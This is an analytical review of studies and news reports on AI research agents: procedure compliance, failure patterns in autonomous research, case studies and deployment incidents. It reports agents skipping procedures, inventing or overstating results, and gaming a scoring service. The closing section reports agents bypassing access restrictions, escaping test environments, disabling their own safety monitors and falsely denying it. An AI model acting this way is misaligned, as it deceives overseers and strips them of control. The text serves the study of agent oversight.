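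Compliance also depended on the instruction's position here. It was 26% when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when it appeared in several places. But wording explained about four times as much of the variation as position did.

Compliance also depended on the type of task. It averaged 97% when agents had to record a reason for each decision, 63% when they had to report findings after each file, and 20% when they had to compare three sources. Only 4% of sessions followed an instruction to mask personal data before analysing it. That task had no batch tool, so the availability of one can't fully explain the noncompliance.

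Shin argues that models follow procedures that their training rewarded, such as giving detailed reasons, and skip the rest. This is plausible, but the study didn't observe the models' training. Another possible explanation is that a record of reasons is part of what the user receives, whereas opening files one by one is not. *VISTA* also found this difference. The 97% figure also doesn't establish that the recorded reasons were the real ones. A research agent might keep an excellent laboratory notebook and still skip some of the work it describes.

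Unusually, Shin's study tried changing both the environment and the model. After Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%. In a separate pilot, Shin fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on examples of correct behaviour. Their rate of choosing the right tool rose to 67%, but their rate of completing the whole procedure stayed at 0%.

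The two results aren't directly comparable, though removing the tool looks far more effective than fine-tuning. Shin removed the tool only for the large models and fine-tuned only the small ones. The fine-tuning pilot had only 24 sessions, and models this small may be unable to manage 50 separate reads however they are trained. Without the tool, any agent that reads the files must read them individually. But a research agent that can run code could write its own batch reader, so its developers would need a gate that checks the log.

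The abstract attributes the gap to the environment rather than the weights, but the main text cites Llama's 24% as a sign that the weights contribute. The main text seems right, since Llama often failed to follow the procedure even without the shortcut.

Shin, the study's only author, also claims that none of about 75 earlier benchmarks measured whether an AI followed a prescribed procedure. But SOPBench had checked the order of an agent's steps more than a year earlier, and OctoBench had scored rule-following from logs. The claim might still hold if limited to procedures that come from the user, as Shin's do, since SOPBench's come from an organisation.

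### Does "undetectable from text" follow?

Shin offers two theorems to explain the gap. The first, about training, assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's text, that the value of the work to the user depends on the agent's actual behaviour, and that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Under these assumptions, training does not favour an agent that read every file over one that batched them if both write the same report.

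That much is sound, but Shin's conclusion that a positive gap is inevitable does not follow. The last step of the proof assumes that the trained agent takes the shortcut. An earlier step constructs an agent that follows the procedure and receives the same reward as one that takes the shortcut, so the assumptions also allow full compliance. Trained agents may well do so in practice because shortcuts take less effort, but that is an empirical claim.

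The assumption about rewards also doesn't hold for all current training. The judge that trained Faraday read the full record of each run, and AgentLTL rewarded a model for the order of its tool calls. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to this kind of training.

The second theorem concerns detection, and relies on a standard result called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the text, B the behaviour, and f(Y) any verdict that a reader reaches from the text alone. Then

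I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, no reader can learn more about the behaviour than the text contains. The inequality doesn't say how much the text contains, which could be a great deal.

To conclude that the gap is undetectable, Shin considers only the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

D = B − E[B | Y]

The best prediction of the behaviour B from the text Y is E[B | Y]. Shin assumes that D is independent of Y, so no reader can learn anything about D from the text. But a supervisor wants to know whether the agent followed the procedure, which is B, and the text may predict that quite well.

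For a yes-or-no question, Shin's assumption that D is independent of the text also amounts to what the theorem was supposed to prove, that the text reveals nothing about compliance. Suppose B is 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it didn't, and let p(y) be the probability of compliance given the text y. If one report makes compliance 90% likely, D is either 0.1 or −0.9. If another makes it 20% likely, D is either 0.8 or −0.2. These values differ, so D depends on the text. Leaving aside the case in which the text settles the matter completely, D can be independent of the text only if p(y) is the same for every text.

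Shin's own data suggest that the text reveals a little. Six models read 29 items and sorted them into three categories. On average they were right 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the best result was 60%. Nine non-expert human readers hardly agreed (κ = 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, though readers who distrusted every report would get the same result. A program that scored the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

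The case for checking logs therefore doesn't depend on the theorem. A supervisor can also make the agent's report more informative, for instance by requiring a detail from each file that a batch summary would leave out. In Smyth and colleagues' study, the agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the planted defects, so a supervisor who has planted a few known errors can get some evidence of whether the review was complete from the report alone.

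## Annotated research runs: where errors start and why they survive review

Besides checking whether an agent followed a procedure, annotators who read the whole record of a research project, including its code and data, can trace a wrong conclusion back to the step that caused it. They can also look for the first sign of the error and for a point where a check could have stopped it, and these three are often at different places in the record.

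*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 800 complete projects in this way. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks from seven scientific fields, most of them built from recent papers. The agent learns what researchers believed before the source paper and which question was still open, but not the paper's method or conclusion. Thirty tasks have a measurable target, and the other 70 provide no score during the work. Eight pairs of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, with about four hours per attempt. The agent had to go from a hypothesis to a written paper and then review its own paper.

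Experts first read complete runs, noted any failures they saw, and grouped these into 45 patterns. Claude Opus 5 then looked for the patterns in all 800 runs, working as an agent that could open the files and rerun code. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, it agreed with them fairly well (κ = 0.75). Agreement was only 0.53 when the same model got the transcript in a single call, largely because it missed more failures. The table gives some of the results.

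| Failure pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own review but didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| Overstated the findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| Wrote code that differs from the method described | 72.1% |
| Missed a serious flaw in its final review | 62.8% |
| Left code errors or numerical faults in the work | 25.8% |
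| Invented results | 15.6% |

The judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run, and only 7.9% of them were engineering faults. That share understates how common engineering faults are, because one scientific mistake can count under several patterns. A broken baseline, for example, might count as a poor comparison, an overstated finding and an uncorrected flaw.

The percentages in the table are probably too high as well. For an ordinary run, the judge had to describe at least 28 problems, including at least three in the review stage. A program returned shorter analyses and required at least five more problems. Even a nearly sound project could hardly get a clean record under these rules, although the judge could describe a problem without assigning it a pattern. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same quotas applied to all of them.

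### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

One agent investigated whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network could. The simple model won by 22.4%, but the neural network's R² was 0.076, barely better than always guessing the average, and the agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. The agent wrote in its review that the neural network baseline was almost certainly broken and the main finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network, or adding the naive forecast that the agent had asked for in its review, would have taken little work.

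Fei and colleagues explain such cases by noting that a self-review is only more text from the same model and need not lead to any change in the paper. Their own prompt never asks for a revision. The agent is told to reread its paper as a sceptical reviewer, name the weakest point and append the review. It is also told to hedge its conclusion if the evidence is weak. An agent that followed the review instructions exactly would therefore leave a known flaw in the paper whenever the weakest point was serious. The 82.5% shows that agents rarely fix such flaws on their own initiative, but leaves open whether they would do so if asked.

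Forcing agents to act on their reviews would still leave many errors. The judge found a missed critical flaw in 502 of the 800 runs and an uncorrected one in 660, so at least 362 runs had both. In one missed case, the agent counted a factor of six twice when calculating how likely a study was to detect an effect, and the review praised the calculation as the paper's strongest contribution. The agent got 23%, while the standard formula gives 8% to 14%.

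False alarms seem to have been rare. The judge found only three runs in which a review reported a flaw that wasn't real, and it rated all three as borderline. Acting on the reviews would therefore have caused little unnecessary rework.

### How one wrong index spread

Another agent compared Aurora, an AI weather model, with HRES, a conventional forecast. It measured each forecast's typical error as

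RMSE = √( Σ w·e² / (T × N × Σw) )

where e is the error at one time and place, w is a weight that depends on latitude, T is the number of times, and N is the number of longitudes. The first sum covers every time and place, and the second covers the latitudes. The data had 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. The agent's code used the wrong array index for N and divided by 121 instead of 240, which multiplied every absolute error by √(240/121), or about 1.41. The agent reported an error of 37.9 metres for Aurora's five-day forecast of the height of a pressure level. The correct figure is about 26.9 metres.

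The agent introduced the mistake while fixing a crash. An earlier version had failed because the weights and the data had incompatible shapes. The agent corrected the weights in the numerator but didn't update the denominator, and the crash went away.

Dividing Aurora's error by that of HRES cancels the factor of 1.41, so the ratios, percentages and rankings were all correct. Aurora still beat HRES, and nothing later in the project looked wrong, including in the agent's review. But the task asked for the absolute error, which was wrong. Under the p^k model, the project failed because one stage failed, even though the later work was sound.

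A gate that rejects numbers missing from the program's output would have accepted 37.9, because the program did produce it. A test with a known answer would have caught the mistake. If a forecast is wrong by exactly one metre everywhere, its RMSE must be one metre, but the agent's code would have returned 1.41. Comparing the result with a published error for the same forecast might also have caught it. The judge found small early errors that spread in this way in 23.8% of runs.

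### Where errors start

*FIRE-Bench* gives an agent a question from a published machine-learning study and tests whether it can rediscover the study's finding. For each wrong or missing claim, a model identified the stage in which the error first arose, and the researchers checked its answer. Most errors began in planning the research or drawing the conclusion, and far fewer in writing or running the code.

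One of the studies measured racial bias in language models that read clinical notes. The original researchers removed every racial cue from the notes, added back a single racial label, and compared the models' predictions across labels. All four agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other racial cues, so they couldn't isolate the effect of race, even if their code ran correctly.

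The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The scoring may exaggerate the role of planning, since it treats the original study's design as the reference. However, plausible alternative findings made up at most 11% of any agent's false claims. On tasks that needed more computing, implementation and execution became the main sources of error.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, looked more closely at when a claim becomes an error. They studied 2,790 runs in which agents answered difficult questions by searching the web, so the study covers literature research but not experiments. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim and marked those that harmed the path to the answer, not counting failed searches or tentative guesses. The harm began when the agent treated an unsupported claim as settled,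 and the agent often reused the claim in later steps without checking it.

Agents searched often but made relatively few errors doing so. Making decisions and writing the final answer were much more error-prone. The annotators found at least one error in 67.7% of all runs and in 36.9% of the runs that succeeded, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the process was sound.

Wang and colleagues also built an auditing system called DRIFT. It lists the agent's claims and records where each one first appears, where later work first depends on it, and whether anything in the run supports it. DRIFT located errors up to 30 percentage points more accurately than other methods of auditing the same runs. A gate would fit naturally between a claim's first appearance and its first use, but DRIFT audits finished runs, and nobody has shown that it can prevent errors in a run still in progress.

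### Inherited errors and overload

An agent can do badly at a late stage because of bad inputs or because of its own mistakes at that stage. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* by replacing the agent's intermediate results with correct ones. Their seven-stage project, which runs from tracking fruit flies on video to the final statistics, tests whether switching on particular neurons with light changes how the flies walk. Agents did each stage separately with correct inputs, then attempted the whole project.

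No agent passed the final stage in a whole-project run, even when given correct fly tracks. When the researchers supplied correct results for all the earlier stages, Claude Code's score on the final stage rose from 0.47 to 0.93 and Codex's from 0.30 to 0.83, where 1 is a pass. Most of the lost score therefore came from errors in earlier stages, not just in tracking.

Errors inherited from earlier stages can't explain the whole drop, however. One stage trains a model to locate 21 points on each fly's body, and its score doesn't depend on earlier stages. Claude Code's score on this stage still fell from 1.38 when it was the only task to 0.70 when it was part of the whole project, and Codex's fell from 1.36 to 0.25. In the whole project, Claude Code trained its models for less time, and Codex left out a standard step that it had always included before. For two of the stages, the agents also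 submitted nearly half of their trained models in a form that the evaluators couldn't use, even though the instructions hadn't changed. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sustaining attention and effort over a long task.

This makes the stage comparison in *ResearchFlow-Eval* harder to interpret. Its main task is to decode movement from brain recordings and establish ten claims about the decoder. Three agents completed the whole project from start to finish, then did each stage separately with the published paper's results as inputs. When they did the stages separately, their overall scores were 12 to 21 points higher, and their scores for carrying out the experiments were 19 to 31 points higher.

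The separate runs removed inherited errors, but they also gave the agent a smaller job, a fresh workspace and the paper's own experiment plan. The plan matters because agents often tested the wrong thing. One claim required the decoder to keep working with 20% of the recorded neurons, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it only with 70%. It also replaced the required baselines with its own. In that run, the agent reported eight of the ten claims as established, and the judge confirmed three.

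### What an outside check could have stopped

Fei and colleagues argue that an outside check can repair an error only if the run contains evidence of it. If the agent's files contradict its paper, a program can compare them. If the agent judges the result uninterpretable in its review, the scaffold can block the paper until the result or the claim changes. But if the agent never considered a second hypothesis, the run contains nothing for the check to compare with the first.

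The table applies this to five errors. In the third, an agent wrote that removing half of a neural network's connections cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file listed 1,191 picojoules for both the full and reduced networks.

| Error | Where it started | Where it became visible | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather errors 1.41 times too large | Incomplete repair of a crash | Only in the absolute values | A test with a known answer |
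| Win over a broken baseline | Training the baseline | Its R², and then the agent's review | Refusing the paper until the baseline or the claim changes |
| Energy saving that never occurred | Writing the paper | Paper and results file disagree | Comparing the two |
| Racial cues left in the notes | Planning | In the input notes, if someone thinks to look | Review of the plan by someone looking for confounders |
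| Robustness tested at the wrong level | Choosing the test | Test and required criterion disagree | Comparing them before the experiment |

Only the third error would be easy to catch with a general program. The others need a test, a criterion or a reviewer suited to the particular project.

A gate on self-review also gives the agent a reason to write milder reviews. If the agent learns that the word "uninterpretable" blocks its paper, deleting the word is easier than retraining the baseline. The scaffold would have to preserve the original review and let someone else decide whether the revision addresses it.

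Agents can also optimize for the score a check returns. In a task on detecting network attacks, an agent called the scoring service 128 times and kept the detection thresholds that did best on the hidden test data. Fei and colleagues therefore recommend, but don't build, a check outside the agent's control on whether the method supports the conclusion.

Their argument about missing hypotheses is right for gates but too pessimistic about scaffolds, which can do more than refuse a paper. A scaffold can ask a second model for rival explanations before the experiments start, much as AutoResearchClaw has model instances debate in different roles. Their main example of an agent stuck on one idea also fits the argument poorly. The agent had read the published method and acknowledged that it worked. It had also considered a data-driven approach but rejected it for lack of a ready-made dataset. An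 outside reviewer could have found these alternatives in the record and questioned the decision to drop them.

### Does the fault lie in the model?

Fei and colleagues conclude that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop" of checking results against the evidence, acting on problems, and asking whether the method was sound. They attribute this to the model because the same failures recur in all eight pairs of model and scaffold.

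The experiment can't establish this. The researchers mention running one model under several scaffolds to separate the model's influence from the scaffold's, but their list of systems contains no such case. Six models ran only in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini only in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash only in Gemini CLI. The agents apparently also shared a prompt with instructions for a review but none for a revision. A failure that appears in every system could come from anything the systems share. In the abstract, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether changing the scaffold could solve the problem.

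Differences between the six models in Claude Code tell us more. The judge found invented results in three of 100 runs for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Since the scaffold was the same, this difference probably comes from the models. The rate of uncorrected flaws varied much less, from 82 to 92 runs, which would fit a common weakness in the models or a common gap in the instructions. Gemini had the lowest rate, at 60, but this isn't necessarily a good sign. Its reviews were superficial in 54 runs, and an agent can't leave a flaw uncorrected in this sense if its review never found it. (GPT-5 mini's reviews were superficial even more often, yet its rate was 87.)

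The fly study ran the same models in different scaffolds, and whether a model passed a stage sometimes depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.36 at locating body points in Codex but 0.46 in the Terminus-2 scaffold, where it never passed that stage. Claude Opus 4.6 passed another stage in two of three attempts in Terminus-2 but in none in Claude Code.

However, every combination failed every attempt at tracking the flies. This stage had no correct answers to compare against, so the agents had to judge their own output. Those in Claude Code and Codex often looked at images of it, as a scientist would. But across the project, they found and fixed a problem less often than they misread the images, dismissed visible faults or looked at the wrong thing. In six of eight tracking attempts with several versions, the agent submitted a version worse than its best. When locating body points, the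 agents had a numerical measure of success, and they submitted their best version in nine of 11 such attempts. Agents in different scaffolds evidently have trouble judging their own work, and a clear criterion makes this much less harmful.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* offers stronger evidence that the model matters. In plain Codex, the overall score rose from 45.0 with GPT-5.5 to 63.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.6 with GPT-6 Astra. Four systems that added research skills or a research workflow to GPT-5.5 scored between 21.4 and 43.0, all below plain Codex with the same model. These figures come from two runs per system on one project, and the two judges sometimes disagreed widely, giving one GPT-6 Astra run 92.3 and 63.5. The lowest of the four scores also reflects mundane failures, a missing software import in one run and a misidentified dataset in the other.

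In the first run, the scaffold affected how many claims the agent reported as established, but not how many the judge confirmed. GPT-5.5 reported none of the ten claims as established in plain Codex, but eight with each of two added libraries of research skills. The judge confirmed one claim in all three cases. In plain Codex, the model also stopped after 18 minutes of a 72-hour budget, although its instructions were to keep working on each claim until the claim met its criterion or 90% of the time was gone.

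A direct test of the model-level explanation would keep Fei and colleagues' tasks and models and change only what happens after the review. One group of agents would work as before, a second would also have to revise the paper, and a third would revise it and then face a gate that compares the revision with the original review. If most of the known flaws disappeared in the second group, the original instructions would have been the main problem. If agents in that group softened the wording but left the broken baseline in place, the case for a deficit in the model would be much stronger, and the third group's results would show how much a gate can compensate for that deficit.

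## Case reports: multi-day projects and incidents in deployed agents

Case reports describe a few projects in detail, usually without a comparison group. They can't show how often something happens, but they cover work that benchmarks rarely include, such as agents spending days or weeks on a question with no published answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such questions and built many procedures into the scaffold.

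### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues took the questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. Agents therefore couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

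Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research projects in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 of model credit and a separate GPU budget for each. The first was to find out whether a language model's "personas", such as a cheerful or cautious manner, can be separated and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was to develop an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. Claude could start subagents, further instances of itself that each do one job. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

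The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, but the reviewers rejected both papers. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The TabPFN agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, praised its honesty about its limitations but called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

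Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median answer was 30%. At that rate, both papers would be rejected about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The logs are more informative than the verdicts because they record how the agents responded to each procedure.

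### What the exploration gate controlled

In trial runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so the researchers added a gate. It kept the agent from starting the paper for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough.

The gate didn't solve the problem. The personas agent planned to test three methods over about 42 hours of exploration. It tested one, saw some positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day but still committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. It had rejected all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours.

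The exception weakened the gate, since a subagent running the same model might accept the same thin exploration. But a strict 48-hour gate might not have helped much either, because it controlled when the agent could start writing, and the agents' mistake was to stop considering alternatives. An agent that settles on a method after five hours can spend the next 43 running larger versions of the same experiment.

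The agents also rejected ideas on very little evidence, often from small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets. If a small test detects a working method only 40% of the time, an agent that drops the method after one failed test will lose it in 60% of cases. An agent that drops it only after three independent tests all fail will lose it in 22%. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too easily left them with their weakest. A better gate might require an adequate test of every planned method before the agent could choose one. Someone would have to define "adequate" for each project, which is much harder than setting a timer.

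### Rules followed and rules broken

The agents' record on other instructions was mixed.

| Instruction | What the agents did | Could a simple program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper to nine pages | Both ran onto a tenth page | Yes |
| Use the one paid review from an outside AI tool | One of the two agents did | Yes |
| Use the remaining budget to improve the paper | Both left more than half of the model credit unspent | The spending, but not its usefulness |
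| Double-check the subagents' work | Caught all five false reports that the researchers found | Partly, by comparing reports with files |

NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for their length without reviewing them. A program that counts pages could have prevented this. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the broken rules to instruction drift, in which the agents lost track of their instructions as the scaffold condensed a growing context. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation here than in *Unfinished-Bench*, where agents usually had the rule in view. The fault in OpenClaw may have made the forgetting worse, because it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, each with some loss of context. But the agent with five restarts followed the rules no better than the one with 14.

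The study's best evidence that a written rule can work comes from the instruction to double-check subagents. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the coordinating agent noticed each time, so none of these results reached a final paper. However, the researchers could count only the false reports they found themselves, and no run left the instruction out for comparison. The check was also relatively easy because the agent could compare a subagent's report with the files, whereas it couldn't look up whether a line of research was worth continuing.

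Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the results went against them, although seven of 11 collaborators had expected selective reporting. Fei and colleagues' judge, by contrast, found overstated findings or hidden negative results in most runs. The definitions partly explain the difference. Kirgis and colleagues counted only papers that deceived a reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported result, which would exclude the overgeneralised conclusion about TabPFN. They also found a security lapse in which one agent saved an access token in its code repository.

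### Reviews that changed the wording

A subagent reviewed each draft, seeing only the paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' main criticisms, such as that the personality traits were hand-picked.

The agents sometimes responded by doing more research. After a first score of 3 out of 10, the personas agent ran stronger experiments, and a later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. More often, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both had enough time and money and could have started a subagent with a clean context.

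The reviewer therefore seems to have noticed most of the serious flaws, but the agents acted on few of them. Fei and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of runs, but their prompt didn't ask for revisions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did revise, but the central flaws remained, so the missing instruction can't fully explain the pattern.

The scaffold may still have contributed. It gave the agent no way to finish without a paper, so an agent that couldn't build an alarm had a reason to argue that nobody could. The reviews also listed fatal flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave them similar weight. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

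The study can't show that requiring the reviewer's acceptance before the agent can finish would work as a remedy. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, and a checkpoint that relied on such a reviewer wouldn't improve anything.

### A second model and a revised scaffold

To test whether OpenClaw was the cause, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This scaffold kept the instructions in one file that the model read at every turn. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another instance of the model reviewed the paper and a loop restarted the work.

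GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budget problem from Opus, which had left most of its credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It again produced a negative finding from experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution. It did register its hypotheses in advance, and it tested its method on a real dataset that changes over time or between settings, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial changes.

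Because the model and the scaffold changed together, the rerun can't separate their effects. It does make it unlikely that a fault specific to OpenClaw caused the main failures. A flaw in the instructions could still have caused them, since both scaffolds used nearly the same instructions.

The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the trial runs, using the logs and OpenClaw's documentation. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems. Li and colleagues likewise got only narrow gains from having a model revise a scaffold. Allowing Opus more reasoning had a clearer effect, with better literature reviews and writing than in the trial runs, but the main failures persisted.

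### When the workflow discourages bold ideas

Kirgis and colleagues mainly blame the agents' judgment, while Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, put more of the blame on the workflow. Their agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network, running roughly 100 experiments that took 2,400 GPU hours. The network could not use spatial attention, the usual mechanism for relating different parts of an image, so the agent couldn't rely on standard recipes. People set the question, changed the instructions between phases and spent an hour or two a day watching for problems. The agent chose, programmed and interpreted every experiment.

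After each experiment, the agent applied a commit-or-discard rule. It kept the change if the network was now more accurate than the best design so far, and undid it otherwise. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this amounts to hill climbing, a search that moves only to a better neighbouring point. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and another by 0.1, but the two together raise it by a full point. The agent would discard each change in turn and never discover the gain.

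The agent's first change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, from 69.7% to 91.1%, about four-fifths of the total improvement on that dataset. Progress then slowed. Only six of the 29 experiments from the 14th to the 42nd helped, by an average of 0.17 points. People then gave the agent access to scientific literature, authorised changes to the code, and required it to cite a source for each idea or declare the idea its own. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76%.

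Safdar and Saadeldin see this jump as evidence that the workflow had caused most of the agent's caution, because the model stayed the same. But the jump mainly shows that the agent used its new permissions. The commit-or-discard rule applied both before and after, so the comparison can't be used to judge its effect. The success rate hardly changed, from 36% in the first phase to 38% in the next, though 38% was higher than the 21% of the slow period. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that several things changed at once and that their assessment of how much each cause contributed is qualitative.

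Some of the caution probably came from the model. After a bold experiment failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Late in the project, it found a design that reached 77.91% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, from a starting point of 77.65%. The next five experiments were narrow variations on this design, and all failed. During this period, the agent called for a "fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but then tried another small variation. The rule determined which results the agent kept and didn't stop it from trying something different. As with the self-reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent had identified the problem but didn't act on it.

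The rule was also a poor test of whether an improvement was real. The agent kept one change that raised accuracy from 95.09% to 95.10%, a difference of one image on CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000, and discarded another with exactly the same gain. The team didn't plan to repeat every accepted experiment with new random seeds, so nobody knows how much of such a difference is chance. The agent kept the winners of dozens of comparisons on the same held-out images, so it probably accumulated some lucky results along with the real improvements.

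The agent also made errors by carrying old conclusions into later phases. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent turned off two training techniques that blend images together. It kept them off for a harder dataset with a larger network, where turning one back on in a mild form raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent rechecked such settings only after a person told it to re-tune them. Safdar and Saadeldin make several suggestions, which they did not test. One is to label each finding with the conditions under which it held and automatically schedule a new test when those conditions change. They also suggest reserving some experiments for untried mechanisms and letting the agent develop several designs in parallel.

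A simpler procedural safeguard did work. The instructions prohibited the agent from training networks on the shared login computer, but it tried to do so early in the project, so the researchers added a script that refused such commands. A program can check where a job is running much more easily than whether an idea is bold enough.

### Four attempts with little scaffolding

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tested how far models could get with basic tools and minimal scaffolding. Six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled the stages from finding an idea to outlining the paper, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. The list of failure modes in *ResearchStudio-Idea* comes from their four attempts. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a 2025 conference that required an AI as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Errors in that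 project were easier to repair because it analysed the answers of existing models instead of training a new one.

In some of the failures, training overrode a written rule. One project needed software for the card game Hanabi, and the model kept choosing an unmaintained package. Even after the researchers specified an alternative, the model would attribute unrelated errors to it and switch back. Repeating an instruction that conflicts with a strong habit may therefore help only temporarily.

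In another project, the agent was supposed to build a planner that searches through possible futures in a learned simulation. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the agent replaced the search with a simpler standard method. A separate evaluation agent noticed that the program no longer matched its name. It also recognised that the experiment couldn't test the hypothesis, because the task was so easy that the new method and the baseline both got perfect safety scores.

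The evaluation agent was less reliable elsewhere. In the project that succeeded, it missed meaningless output until a person intervened. Trehan and Chopra found that evaluators often relied on the experiment agent's own reports, which emphasised good news, instead of looking at the raw logs. They recommend checking every stage against the original data, and writing code in a separate step from running it so that a check can happen in between. In the planner project, such a check might have caught the substitution before the agent spent time on the wrong experiment.

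Trehan and Chopra started with a minimal scaffold, then added session logs, shared configuration files, tests and increasingly detailed instructions as problems appeared. People also chose the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. The study included no ablations, so it can't show which of these measures helped.

The agents in Trehan and Chopra's study often declared success despite obvious failure, while those in Kirgis and colleagues' study abandoned attractive claims that their results didn't support. Better training may explain the difference, since Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model in the other study. But they also gave their agents repeated blind reviews and an instruction to double-check subagents. Running the older models in the newer scaffold would help separate these explanations.

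### Incidents that developers report

AI companies see far more agent runs than any research team, and some publish accounts of serious failures, but they rarely report how many runs went well. Without that number, readers can't tell whether ten incidents came from 1,000 runs or ten million. Reports may also increase only because the company has become better at finding incidents. A single report can still prove that a failure is possible in real use, and sometimes that an existing safeguard didn't prevent it.

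An OpenAI model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, found a useful new training schedule. According to IT Brief UK, its instructions were to report the results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's public rules called for submitting them to a public website. The model followed the public rules and bypassed restrictions on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A restriction that works for one model may therefore fail with a more persistent successor, even if the scaffold is unchanged.

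*OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* reports that OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor of public policy, told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard. This monitoring addresses the weakness that Kurady and colleagues describe, in which a sequence of actions is unacceptable even though each step looks acceptable. However, nobody has repeated the run with the new monitor in place, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have stopped the model.

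Monitoring also fails if human supervisors, like agents, don't act on correct warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

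In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interfered with monitoring during internal coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.1 Sol agent, which had been told not to send messages in the workplace chat, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while bringing in code from another project, then denied to the programmer that it had done so. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring turned off.

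*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) and *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) likewise describe agents that were carrying out assigned tasks. OpenAI couldn't say whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade oversight. Clearer instructions might help an agent that misunderstood its permissions, but would do little against a tendency to avoid monitoring. Keeping the monitor's settings out of the agent's reach would guard against this kind of interference in either case. The false denial is a separate problem, which a supervisor could detect by comparing the agent's answer with the log.

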